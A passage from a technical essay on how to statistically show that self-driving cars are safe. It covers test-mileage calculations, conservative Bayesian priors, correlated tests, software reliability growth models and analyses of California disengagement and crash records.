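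Here, 95% confidence means that a car at least as deadly as a human driver would produce such a record at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this car is safer than a human driver, which requires a prior to calculate.

The blog Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people and those deaths are not independent. The objection is fair, but the correction would only raise RAND's 275 million miles to about 300 million, based on the blog's figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes.

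### Harder questions take billions of miles

A record with no deaths gives assessors only an upper bound on the rate. To estimate the rate itself, they need data that includes deaths. If they count x deaths, the 95% interval extends about 1.96√x on either side of x, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. Kalra and Paddock's target of 20% precision therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

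Proving an improvement is harder still. The table gives their results for deaths and for two more frequent events.

| What the test must show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human one, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
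| Rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileages in the last row give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For deaths, a 50% chance would take about 5 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving by the hundred cars.

*Automated Driving System Safety*, a 2020 paper from the engineering society SAE, criticises such estimates, including those from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, for using the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't apply to RAND's 275-million-mile figure, which comes from an exact formula. RAND did use the Gaussian for the larger distances, but dozens of deaths would be expected over those distances. In the 5-billion-mile test, an exact Poisson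 calculation gives a car no better than a human about a 7% chance of passing, rather than the 5% RAND intended. This is worth correcting, but the required distance would still be impractically long.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show that self-driving cars are safe through test driving alone and need other evidence, such as simulation and pilot studies. Their formulas cannot include that evidence, but a Bayesian analysis can include it in the prior.

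### With no failures, the prior decides

Ben's prior was equivalent to having already seen two failures, and it mattered less once he added three real ones. With no real failures, the whole count comes from the prior.

The number of test miles needed depends on the prior, even among priors that are meant to express ignorance and contain no information about cars. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, needs 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence, the same as RAND's method. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to low rates and needs only about 176 million.

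Real information about cars doesn't necessarily settle how many test miles are needed. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The distance she needs depends on how she assigns the other 10%. If she assigns it all to a rate of one death per million miles, she needs only about 750,000 miles without a death to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If she assigns it all to a rate just above the human one, she needs 69 million, more than ninety times as many, though her stated belief is the same.

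Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a prior chosen because it looks plausible or simplifies the algebra usually assumes more than the assessor knows. With plentiful data, the extra assumptions would have little effect on the result, but when a test produces few or no failures, they largely determine it.

### Looking for the worst prior

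Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a full prior. Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in 2011, and engineers first applied it to systems such as nuclear protection software, which must pass their tests without failure. Zhao and his co-authors extended it to tests with a few failures in the 2019 paper and then in a longer one, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

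The assessor begins by stating only what she can defend. In the papers' example, this is two beliefs about λ, the chance of a fatal event per mile:

- With probability θ, λ is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The example sets ε at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundredth of the human rate, and θ at 90%.
- λ is certainly no lower than 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

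The 90% might be based on a simple backup that brings the car to a safe stop. If the backup uses no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods, and the assessor can ask what fraction of earlier systems verified the same way turned out to have no safety faults.

Infinitely many priors fit these two beliefs. Each, combined with the test record, gives a posterior probability that λ is below a required bound p, here the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The method finds the prior that makes this probability lowest and reports that minimum probability. If the two stated beliefs are right, the assessor's confidence cannot be lower than this, whatever else she believes.

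Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior has all its probability on just two rates. Their proof divides the possible rates into those that meet the goal, those that miss the goal but satisfy the bound, and those that break the bound. Within each range, all the probability can be moved to a single well-chosen rate without changing the posterior. The middle range supports the claim, and the assessor's statements don't require any probability there, so in the worst prior all of that probability is moved to rates that break the bound.

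What remains is to place the two lumps. After a clean record, the good lump goes at ε, since of all the rates that meet the goal this one makes a clean record least likely. The bad lump goes just above p, since of all the rates that break the bound this one makes a clean record most likely. For n miles without a death, Bayes' rule then gives

P(λ ≤ p | no deaths in n miles) ≥ θ exp(−εn) / [θ exp(−εn) + (1 − θ) exp(−pn)]

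Setting the right-hand side to 0.95 and solving for n gives the distance needed.

| Prior confidence θ that the car meets the goal | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The papers give the figures for 10% and 90%. The 50% figure comes from the same formula and is close to RAND's 275 million miles. In this example, the method therefore reduces the miles needed only if the assessor is initially more than 50% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver.

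The 69 million miles are fairly weak evidence, because a car with the human fatality rate would have a 47% chance of driving that far without a death. The test halves the assessor's doubt, from 10% to 5%, and the rest of the assessor's confidence comes from the engineering argument behind the 90%. The method is conservative about the shape of the prior but accepts θ as given. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that how to justify such strong prior beliefs still needs investigation.

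The formula also cannot support a bound tighter than ε, however long the clean record, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that the car does better than its goal.

Less dangerous machines need far fewer test miles. For a farm or inspection vehicle with a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles and a required bound of one per 1,000, an assessor with θ at 90% needs about 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the classical calculation.

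### What one death does

Suppose that the car kills someone at the end of the 69 million miles. The probability of the record at rate λ is now proportional to λexp(−λn). In the worst prior, the good lump moves from ε down to 10⁻¹⁵, because a death is least probable for a car that safe. The guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to about two in a million.

If the company attributes the death to bad luck and keeps driving, the conservative method requires about 1.56 billion miles in total, with no further deaths, to return to 95% confidence. An assessor with a uniform prior would need about 435 million. The papers' one-death example uses a tighter bound of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, which requires 3.88 billion miles under the conservative method and 1.15 billion under the uniform prior.

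Much of this gap comes from the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, which had no effect while the record was clean. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² cuts the 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million. Raising it to ε, so that no car can be better than the goal, cuts them to about 500 million. After one death, the result therefore depends heavily on a floor that an assessor may have chosen casually because it seemed too small to matter.

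### A prior is only worst for one question

Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior depends on the question, so an assessor who finds it for one question and reuses it for others gets optimistic answers.

Suppose an assessor holds the beliefs above about a car that has driven one million miles without a death. The worst prior for her confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human puts its 10% just above the human rate. With that prior, the car's expected death rate is about 0.12 per 100 million miles, roughly a ninth of the human rate. A different prior is worse for the expected death rate. It also fits her beliefs but puts the 10% near one death per million miles, which gives about 3.9 per 100 million miles, more than three times the human rate.

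### Confidence bootstrapping

A few test cars would take decades to drive 69 million miles, and a company that deploys thousands of cars to get there sooner exposes the public to the risk it is trying to measure. Bishop and colleagues have proposed expanding deployment in stages, a method they call confidence bootstrapping. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how conservative inference gives a lower bound on the chance of completing a limited amount of future driving without a failure. The deployment policy uses that bound to limit risk early on, and safe operation raises the bound for later stages.

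Before any driving, the assessor with the 90% belief can guarantee only about a 90% chance that the first stage passes without a death, since the remaining 10% of her belief might be on a terrible rate. The company therefore keeps the first stage small. Once the cars have driven n miles without a death, terrible rates are no longer credible. The worst remaining case puts the 10% on a rate that gave the cars roughly an even chance of driving those n miles without a death. The chance of driving another n miles without a death is still at least 97.4%, and the chance for a further tenth of n is at least 99.6%. Each stage can therefore double the total mileage, so a million miles without a death can justify a second million, followed by two million more if that stage also passes without a death.

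These figures hold as long as the stages are short enough that a car meeting its goal would almost certainly have no deaths during them. They are better than the 50:50 odds that Littlewood and Strigini found, starting from a flat prior, for a clean record continuing for as long again. The improvement comes entirely from the 90% belief, so a company with no engineering case to support that belief gains nothing from the scheme.

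The guarantee for each stage is also weaker than showing that the car is "safer than a human driver", which still takes 69 million miles. A car several times more dangerous than a human driver can easily drive its next million miles without a death. The evidence accumulates only if the car and the roads stay the same between stages, so a software update raises the separate problem of how much of the old record still applies.

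### When the tests are correlated

All of these calculations treat each mile as an independent trial. But a sudden change in conditions can cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, and software that has corrupted its internal state may keep failing until someone restarts it. The model in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets an assessor be unsure whether tests are independent by adding a second unknown, the chance that a test fails given that the previous one failed. If this equals the overall chance of failure, the tests are independent, and if it is higher, failures cluster.

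In their baseline example, a safety system responds to occasional demands. The assessor is 75% confident that it fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and the requirement is at most one in 10,000. The table applies their result to an assessor who also gives clustering a 1% chance.

| Failure-free tests | Guaranteed confidence, assuming independence | With a 1% chance of clustering |
|---|---|---|
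| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 200,000 | Over 99.9% | 91% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1 million | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Past a certain point, more successful tests make the assessor less confident. The worst prior now includes a system that narrowly misses the requirement and whose tests all succeed or all fail together. Such a system has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, whether it takes ten tests or ten million. A system that exactly meets its goal can fail independently on each test, so it should fail about ten times in a million tests. A long enough perfect record therefore favours the first system, whose tests reveal almost nothing about its reliability. Salako and Zhao mention realistic ways that test results could be linked like this, such as test cases that are too easy or a scoring program that misses failures.

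A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the claim they support. In another of the paper's examples, with 100,000 tests and no failures, an assessor who assumes independence can claim with 99% confidence that the failure chance is below 4.7 in 100,000. If she gives clustering a probability of just 0.35%, she can claim only that the failure chance is below one in ten, a bound about 2,000 times higher.

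A perfect score is no longer suspicious if the assessor can argue that the system may contain no faults at all. If she replaces the original goal with a 75% belief that the system is fault-free, her confidence levels off at about 98.7%. Such a belief may be reasonable for a simple nuclear protection system, but Salako and Zhao don't expect a car that relies on machine learning to be free of faults.

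The other solution is to observe a failure. One failure among many successes proves that the tests do not all have the same outcome, which rules out the most damaging explanation. Confidence can then approach certainty if the successes continue, though each failure greatly increases the miles required, and consecutive failures increase them more than isolated ones. This does not work if the assessor starts out at least as confident that outcomes cluster as that the car meets the engineering goal. Her guaranteed confidence then stays at zero after a few isolated failures, no matter how long the car drives, so she should find better evidence before she starts the test.

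### When the log does not say what went wrong

Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor inside a self-driving car. At each decision, it either allows the car's planned move or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger, and many logs record failures without distinguishing between the two.

The type is hard to record when the monitor intervenes, because the car brakes and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Someone has to reconstruct that from the data, often in a simulator, and the reconstruction may be wrong. When the monitor allows a move, later events usually show whether that was right.

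If there have been no failures, assessors need the same number of clean decisions whether or not their logs record failure types. After one failure, their conclusions can differ completely. Suppose the assessor has set a floor on the monitor's total failure chance but not on the chance of each type of failure. If her log records only that a failure occurred, some finite number of further successes will restore her confidence. With the numbers from the car example, this would take about 1.56 billion decisions in total. If the log records the failure as a missed danger, her guaranteed confidence drops to zero and stays there, however many successes follow.

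The reason is that the assessor's stated beliefs allow a good monitor whose rare failures are all false alarms. A single missed danger rules out such a monitor. If the worst prior puts all the probability of a good monitor on this kind, one missed danger reduces that probability to zero. A log that doesn't record failure types hides this possibility, because any good monitor with a failure rate above the floor can produce a failure of some sort. Taking the worst prior for the total failure rate therefore covers only the worst case that the log can distinguish, so a conservative method applied to coarse data can give an optimistic claim.

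The gap is infinite partly because the monitor may have exactly zero chance of one type of failure. Salako and Muhammad also consider an assessor who sets a separate floor for each type, which makes the required number of decisions finite again. With both floors at 10⁻¹⁵ and the same bound as before, their formulas give about 1.57 billion decisions for the typed log and 1.49 billion for the untyped one, a difference of only 5%. But if the bound is twice the engineering goal, the typed log needs about twice as many decisions as the untyped one. The harm from using a coarse log therefore depends heavily on what else the assessor can justify and on how close the claimed bound is to the engineering goal.

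### Are worst-case priors too pessimistic to use?

The worst-case prior allows only two exact values for a car's death rate, which nobody believes. It also depends on the test result, since the lower of its two rates is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ if the record is clean and 10⁻¹⁵ if there has been a death. No assessor could have held both priors before the test. The method might also seem useless for making decisions, because one death cuts confidence from 95% to two in a million, and any large fleet will eventually be involved in one.

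Salako and Muhammad reply that no one is expected to hold the worst prior. It is consistent with everything the assessor was willing to state, so the doubt it produces is justified until she states something more. Zhao and colleagues add that the method is not always the more pessimistic one, as the 69 million miles show. When the method does not support a claim, the assessor can also see what evidence is missing. After a death, for example, our assessor could get most of her lost miles back by defending a higher floor, and engineers can investigate whether a higher floor is justified.

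This seems right for a regulator deciding whether to grant a permit, who wants to know if the evidence is strong enough to require acceptance. It is less convincing for other decisions. Kalra and Paddock point out that wrongly rejecting a safer car also harms people, because they keep driving in the meantime. A lower bound on confidence doesn't account for that harm. An insurer setting a premium, or a city comparing driverless taxis with human-driven ones, needs a best estimate of the death rate as well as a guarantee. To get that estimate, they have to choose an ordinary prior and defend it, and they can use the conservative result to check how much their answer depends on the choice. If an ordinary prior gives 96% confidence and the worst one gives 95%, the shape of the prior hardly matters, but if the worst one gives two in a million, nearly all of the confidence comes from the assessor's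 assumptions.

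## Test cars whose software keeps changing: the California disengagement records

Developers fix faults and install new software while they test their cars, but the mileage calculations for fatal crashes assume that the car stays the same throughout. If the fixes work, the failure rate falls, and an assessor who pools all the miles will overestimate the current rate. But detecting a change in the rate takes many more failures than there are fatal crashes.

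A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, in which either the car hands over control or the test driver takes it. Disengagements are not crashes and need not involve any danger, but they are frequent enough to analyse statistically. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their disengagements and mileage. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019. It left out earlier reports, which gave monthly totals but no exact dates.

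| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Per thousand miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 |

The most recent of these 479 disengagements is nearly seven years old, so assessors can't use them to judge how well the companies' cars drive now. They still illustrate what assessors can learn about a system that changes during the test.

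California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since changed what testers must report, under regulations it announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The old rule covered every exit from autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the new one covers a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, which means a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The rules also expand reporting on immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Some provisions took effect immediately and the state is phasing in others, according to Land Line's *California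 DMVs adopt new AV rules*. Anyone who joins the old series to the new one will probably see the rate drop sharply because fewer takeovers are counted, even if the software has not improved.

### A rate that varies with time

The homogeneous Poisson process has a single rate λ. A nonhomogeneous Poisson process replaces it with a function λ(t), while failures still arrive independently of one another. The expected number of failures between times s and t is the area under the rate curve, known as the cumulative rate:

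Λ(s, t) = ∫ λ(u) du, from u = s to u = t

The number of failures in that period follows the same Poisson formula as before, with Λ(s, t) in place of λt.

A test car's software changes over time, but its exposure is measured in miles. Hong and colleagues therefore write the disengagement rate for car i on day t as λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t), where xᵢ(t) is the distance it drives that day and λ₀(t) is the rate per mile, shared by all cars. Suppose the rate per thousand miles is 0.12 in one month and 0.08 in the next. A car that drives 1,000 miles in the first month and 3,000 in the second should average 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36 disengagements, and its chance of having none is exp(−0.36), or 70%.

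As with a constant rate, failures can change the forecast only if the analyst leaves some of the curve's parameters unknown.

### What the growth models assume about repairs

Software reliability growth models derive the shape of the curve from assumptions about repairs. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, lists the Jelinski-Moranda model among the earliest. A program starts with N faults, each of which adds the same amount φ to the failure rate. Every failure reveals one fault, and developers remove it at once without creating another. While the program is waiting for its ith failure, the rate is

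λᵢ = φ × (N − (i − 1))

With 20 faults that each add 0.01 per thousand miles, the rate starts at 0.20, falls to 0.15 after five repairs, and reaches zero after twenty. If N and φ are known, every failure is good news because its repair lowers the rate by 0.01, whereas for Ben every failure was bad news. If N is unknown, a burst of failures has both effects, because the repairs remove faults but the burst also suggests there were more to begin with.

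The model assumes perfect, immediate repair, which Tian notes is infeasible for faults found in the field. Tian adds that in practice developers need only remove faults faster than they add them. One variant of the model multiplies i − 1 by a factor p below 1, so that some repairs have no effect.

The Goel-Okumoto model is a continuous version of Jelinski-Moranda:

Λ(t) = N(1 − exp(−bt)), so λ(t) = Nb exp(−bt)

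Here N is the expected total number of failures. Each fault has probability exp(−bt) of staying hidden until t, and developers remove it when it appears. With N = 20 and b = 0.01 per thousand miles, the rate falls from 0.20 to 0.074 failures per thousand miles after 100,000 miles, with 12.6 failures expected by then. If N and b are known, the rate at a given mileage doesn't depend on how many failures have occurred.

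The Musa-Okumoto model assumes diminishing returns:

Λ(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt), so λ(t) = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt)

This is equivalent to λ = λ₀ exp(−θΛ), so each expected failure lowers the rate by the same percentage. Early repairs therefore lower the rate most, as they would if the faults that cause the most failures tended to appear first. The expected number of failures grows without limit, whereas in the Goel-Okumoto model it levels off at N.

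These models can give similar failure rates during a test and very different ones afterwards. With λ₀ = 0.2 and θ = 0.05, the Musa-Okumoto curve starts at the same rate as the Goel-Okumoto example and initially falls at the same speed. After 100,000 miles its rate is 0.10 failures per thousand miles, compared with 0.074. After a million miles it predicts one failure per 55,000 miles, while the Goel-Okumoto curve predicts one per 110 million. A dozen failures in the first 100,000 miles would be too few to show which forecast is right.

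The last of the four, the power-law process, is also called the Weibull process:

Λ(t) = (t/η)^β, so λ(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1)

The rate falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1. With β = 0.5, the second ten failures should take three times as long to arrive as the first ten. Ruggeri, in *Bayesian Statistics*, explains that repairs in a nonhomogeneous Poisson process are "minimal", meaning they return the system to the reliability it had just before it failed. Any improvement comes with accumulated time or use, not from any single repair.

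Bayesian updating of the power-law process is almost as easy as Ben's if β is known. If the cumulative rate is M × t^β and M has a gamma prior with parameters a and b, then after n failures by time T the posterior for M is gamma with parameters a + n and b + T^β. The only change is that T^β replaces T. In practice β is usually unknown too, and the analyst has to use simulation.

Ruggeri also points out that if improvement stops at time y, the rate stays at λ(y) from then on. This happens when a company freezes its software for release. The exponential model then applies again, with a rate estimated from the period of improvement.

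With enough testing, all the improving curves approach a rate of zero. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* questions this for AI, because some errors may be intrinsic to an algorithm and impossible to remove. It cites a 1990 proposal by Bastani and Chen to add two independent Poisson processes, one with a falling rate and one with a constant rate. The total rate then levels off above zero, which seems more realistic for a car that relies on machine learning.

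### When a repair can make the car worse

In the Littlewood-Verrall model, each repair produces a new version with its own constant failure rate λᵢ, so the waiting time for the ith failure is exponential. Since λᵢ is unknown, the model treats it as a draw from a gamma distribution like Ben's prior, with α in place of a and ψ(i) in place of b. ψ(i) increases with i, and Tian gives β₀ + β₁i as one common choice. The average rate, α/ψ(i), therefore falls with each repair, but each λᵢ is a separate draw, so any given repair may raise the actual rate.

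With α = 2 and ψ(i) = 10i thousand miles, the average rate is 0.2 per thousand miles for the first version, 0.1 for the second, 0.040 for the fifth and 0.033 for the sixth. The second version still has a 26% chance of being worse than the first, and the sixth has a 43% chance of being worse than the fifth.

Averaging over λᵢ gives the same kind of survival formula as Ben's:

P(version i drives t without a failure) = (ψ(i) / (ψ(i) + t))^α

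The fifth version's chance of driving 10,000 miles without a failure is (50/60)², or 69%. After it fails and developers repair it, the sixth version's chance is (60/70)², or 73%. The second figure is the same whether the fifth version lasted 2,000 miles or 40,000, because the model assumes that one version's failure rate gives no information about the next version's. If α and ψ are fixed, the analyst raises her forecast after every failure and cannot learn from the data whether the repairs are working.

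She can find out, provided she is uncertain about ψ. Suppose that after four failures she gives a 50% probability to the growth curve ψ(i) = 10i and 50% to a flat one, ψ(i) = 10, under which repairs change the rate at random but don't improve it on average. The flat curve gives any version a (10/20)², or 25%, chance of driving 10,000 miles without a failure. Her forecast for the fifth version is therefore the average of the growth curve's 69% and the flat curve's 25%, which is 47%.

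When the fifth version fails after t thousand miles, she weights each curve by the probability density of that waiting time under that curve, αψ^α / (ψ + t)^(α+1).

| | Fails after 2,000 miles | Fails after 40,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Density under the growth curve | 0.0356 | 0.0069 |
| Density under the flat curve | 0.1157 | 0.0016 |
| New probability of the growth curve | 24% | 81% |
| Chance that the sixth version drives 10,000 miles without a failure | 36% | 64% |

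A quick failure now lowers her forecast from 47% to 36%, and a late one raises it to 64%. She has learned about the developers' ability to improve the car, while still assuming that each version has a new rate.

That fresh start is probably too drastic, because most updates leave most of the software alone, so a good version is likely to be followed by another good one. Ruggeri describes a model that allows for this. The software is in one of a few hidden states, such as "good" and "bad", each with its own unknown constant failure rate, and it may switch states after a failure. The analyst learns the rates and the chances of switching from the same record. Ruggeri applies a two-state version to 136 failures from a well-known software dataset.

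### Testing the forecasts on Waymo's record

Growth models give different forecasts, and their assumptions don't reliably show which one will forecast best. Zhao and colleagues therefore judged the models by their past forecasts. They applied eight models, including Goel-Okumoto, Musa-Okumoto and Littlewood-Verrall, to 528 Waymo disengagements from 51 months of testing. After each disengagement, the models forecast the median distance to the next one.

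To check calibration, Zhao and colleagues took each observed wait and recorded the probability that each model had assigned to a wait of that length or shorter. For a well-calibrated model, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most of the models were systematically biased. Goel-Okumoto tended to be optimistic and Littlewood-Verrall pessimistic, while Musa-Okumoto seemed the best calibrated. The team then corrected each model for its past bias, which brought the forecasts closer together. They also compared two models at a time by taking the ratio of the densities the models had assigned to each observed wait and multiplying these ratios together, as our analyst did with her two curves.

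Their best estimate of the median distance to Waymo's next disengagement was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If the distances between disengagements were exponential, that would imply a rate of roughly 0.09 per thousand miles, close to the 0.083 in the table above. One weakness is that the data gave only monthly totals, so the team had to place the disengagements at random within each month. They repeated the placement to check how much it affected the result.

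No growth model can detect a bad update until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider these models unsuitable for deciding whether a car meets a very demanding safety requirement, even if the models' forecasts have been accurate so far. The delay is short for disengagements, since Waymo's fleet had one about every three days in the two years that Hong and colleagues studied. But thousands of cars could run a dangerous update for a long time before the record of deaths showed it. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference for that problem instead.

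### Three formulas and a flexible curve

Hong and colleagues fitted the Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and "Weibull" formulas to each company's record. On the Gompertz curve, failures can accumulate slowly, then faster, then slowly again. The "Weibull" curve, Λ(t) = θ₁[1 − exp(−θ₂t^θ₃)], levels off at θ₁ and becomes Goel-Okumoto when θ₃ = 1. It is different from the power-law process, which shares its name.

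They compared these with a spline, a smooth curve made by joining short polynomial pieces. Their spline can take almost any shape as long as the cumulative number of failures never goes down. In their simulations, it was less precise than the Gompertz formula when that formula was right, but more accurate when the formula was badly wrong and there was plenty of data. They compared fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as a model makes the data more probable and rises by two for each parameter. A lower score is better.

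| Company | Best formula | Its AIC minus the spline's | Fitted rate per thousand miles, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Gompertz | 13.5 | About 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | Gompertz | 1.3 | About 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | Weibull | 19.0 | About 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | Musa-Okumoto | −1.1 | About 0.6 throughout |

The three formulas fitted to Waymo's data scored within one point of each other, so two years of data and 224 disengagements were not enough to tell which account of repairs was right. The spline scored much better than all three, which suggests that no simple account of steady repair explains how the rate changed. Even the Gompertz curve did not fall steadily. With the parameter values that Hong and colleagues report, it gives Waymo a rate of about 0.076 at the start, 0.094 after eight months and 0.056 at the end.

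Cruise is the clearest success for a growth model. Its fitted rate fell by about three-quarters, and the spline fitted barely better than the Gompertz formula. Assuming a constant rate and pooling all of Cruise's miles would have given 0.12 per thousand miles at the end of the period, more than double the fitted rate of about 0.05.

Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is much less certain. In the first 200 days, all of its disengagements came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day, so the high starting rate is based on very little driving. None of the three formulas fit the record well, either.

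For Zoox, the best-fitting Musa-Okumoto curve had θ = 0, which makes it a homogeneous Poisson process, the exponential model with an unknown rate. The estimated rate was 0.593 per thousand miles, with a 95% interval from 0.459 to 0.767. Ben could have updated this model with his two additions.

Hong and colleagues also checked whether some cars were more prone to disengagements than others from the same company. They multiplied each car's rate by an unobserved factor, or frailty, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1. The estimated variance of this factor was almost zero for all four companies. This supports pooling the cars only weakly, because Cruise had only about one disengagement for every two cars. For Pony AI, the effect of two unusual cars may also be hard to separate from the effect of an early date.

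### Is there a trend at all?

A fitted curve will nearly always slope up or down. A trend test measures how surprising that slope would be if the true rate were constant.

The Laplace test can detect a trend in the failure rate without fitting a curve. If the rate is constant, each failure is equally likely to fall anywhere in the exposure, so the average position of n failures should be close to the midpoint. The standard error of that average is 1/√(12n) of the total exposure, or about 6,500 miles for 20 failures in 100,000 miles. To show improvement at the usual 5% level (two-sided), the average position would have to be about 37,000 miles or earlier. Positions must be measured in miles rather than dates, because a fleet that drives more each month will have most of its failures late in the period even if its rate per mile never changes.

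In their 2026 reanalysis of the California records, Pan and colleagues tested the slope of a fitted curve. They modelled the number of disengagements in month t as Poisson with mean

exp(α + βt) × miles driven that month

The rate is constant if β is zero and falls by the same percentage every month if β is negative. The estimate of β for Waymo is −0.021, with a standard error of 0.011. This is 1.9 standard errors below zero, which is weak evidence of improvement and just misses the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96.

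That standard error relies on the Poisson assumption that the variance of each month's count equals its mean. Pan and colleagues checked this with the dispersion,

φ = [sum over months of (count − fitted count)² / fitted count] / (number of months − 2)

which should be close to 1 for Poisson data. For Waymo it was 2.03, so the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they should have. The quasi-Poisson correction keeps the estimated slope but multiplies its standard error by √φ. Waymo's rises from 0.011 to 0.016, and the estimate is now only 1.3 standard errors from zero. In effect, the 224 disengagements are worth about 110 independent ones.

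| Company | Dispersion φ | Monthly trend β | Corrected standard error | Implied change over 24 months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −40% (−72% to +28%) |
| Cruise | 1.09 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −82% (−90% to −69%) |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −97% (−99.6% to −78%) |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +21% (−59% to +258%) |

The last column follows from their estimates. Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved by this measure, even after the correction. Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor Waymo rather than claiming it has improved.

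The lack of a detected trend doesn't show that the rate is constant. If Waymo's rate had halved over the two years, a test with a standard error of 0.016 would have had only about a 44% chance of detecting it. Zoox's interval is even wider, ranging from a drop of more than half to a more than threefold increase. Its flat curve mostly reflects how little Zoox drove, so it supports the exponential model less than it seemed to.

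The correction also does not explain the extra variation. Pan and colleagues suggest that disengagements may cluster in certain months, or that the mix of cars and routes may have changed. The shape of the curve could also contribute. If Waymo's rate rose and then fell, as the Gompertz fit implies, a curve that can only rise or only fall will be too high in some months and too low in others, which increases the estimated dispersion. These explanations are consistent with the finding that the cars were alike, because a new software version or a harder route can raise the rate of every car in a fleet in the same month.

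### The driver is part of the measurement

The most serious objection to these records is that a disengagement usually depends on both what the car does and whether the test driver decides to take over. Pan and colleagues call disengagement a "human-gated surrogate" because it misses hazardous behaviour that the driver does not interrupt.

Suppose that a car gets into a dangerous situation 0.10 times per thousand miles. Its driver takes over in 90% of these cases, and also takes over 0.05 times per thousand miles as a precaution, so the company reports 0.14 disengagements per thousand miles. A year later the software is no better, but the driver has come to trust it. He takes over in only 70% of the dangerous situations and makes only 0.02 precautionary takeovers per thousand miles. The reported rate falls 36%, to 0.09, while the rate of dangerous situations without a takeover triples from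 0.01 to 0.03. An analyst who fitted a growth model to the reported rates would attribute the fall to repairs.

Zhao and colleagues argue that better software probably makes drivers less able to intervene when they need to, because it changes their trust in the car and their awareness of the road. They also warn that treating disengagements per mile as a safety score gives companies a reason to improve the score without making the car safer. A company could do this by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

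The case for using disengagements anyway is that the alternatives are worse for studying trends. Collisions are much rarer, and Hong and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell who was responsible for one. Zhao and colleagues still find disengagement forecasts useful for planning road tests. That seems reasonable, since a test manager needs to know how often drivers will take over, whatever their reasons.

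California's new rule excludes routine deactivations that have nothing to do with safety. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the DMV says that the old reports contained too many of these. The change will make the count less sensitive to cautious drivers. But a system failure during testing still enters the count only if the driver takes over, so a driver who trusts the car too much will still make it look more reliable than it is.

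## Driverless cars in public service: crash rates across software versions

Under California's old definition, a disengagement required a test driver, so assessors of driverless taxis count crashes instead. In the United States, operators must report these crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo publishes its reports alongside its mileage, which had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026.

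Smaller fleets are harder to assess. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counts 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes serious enough for a police report. The researchers could not calculate a rate for either company because only Waymo's mileage was available. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million.

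### Injury crashes in 271 million miles

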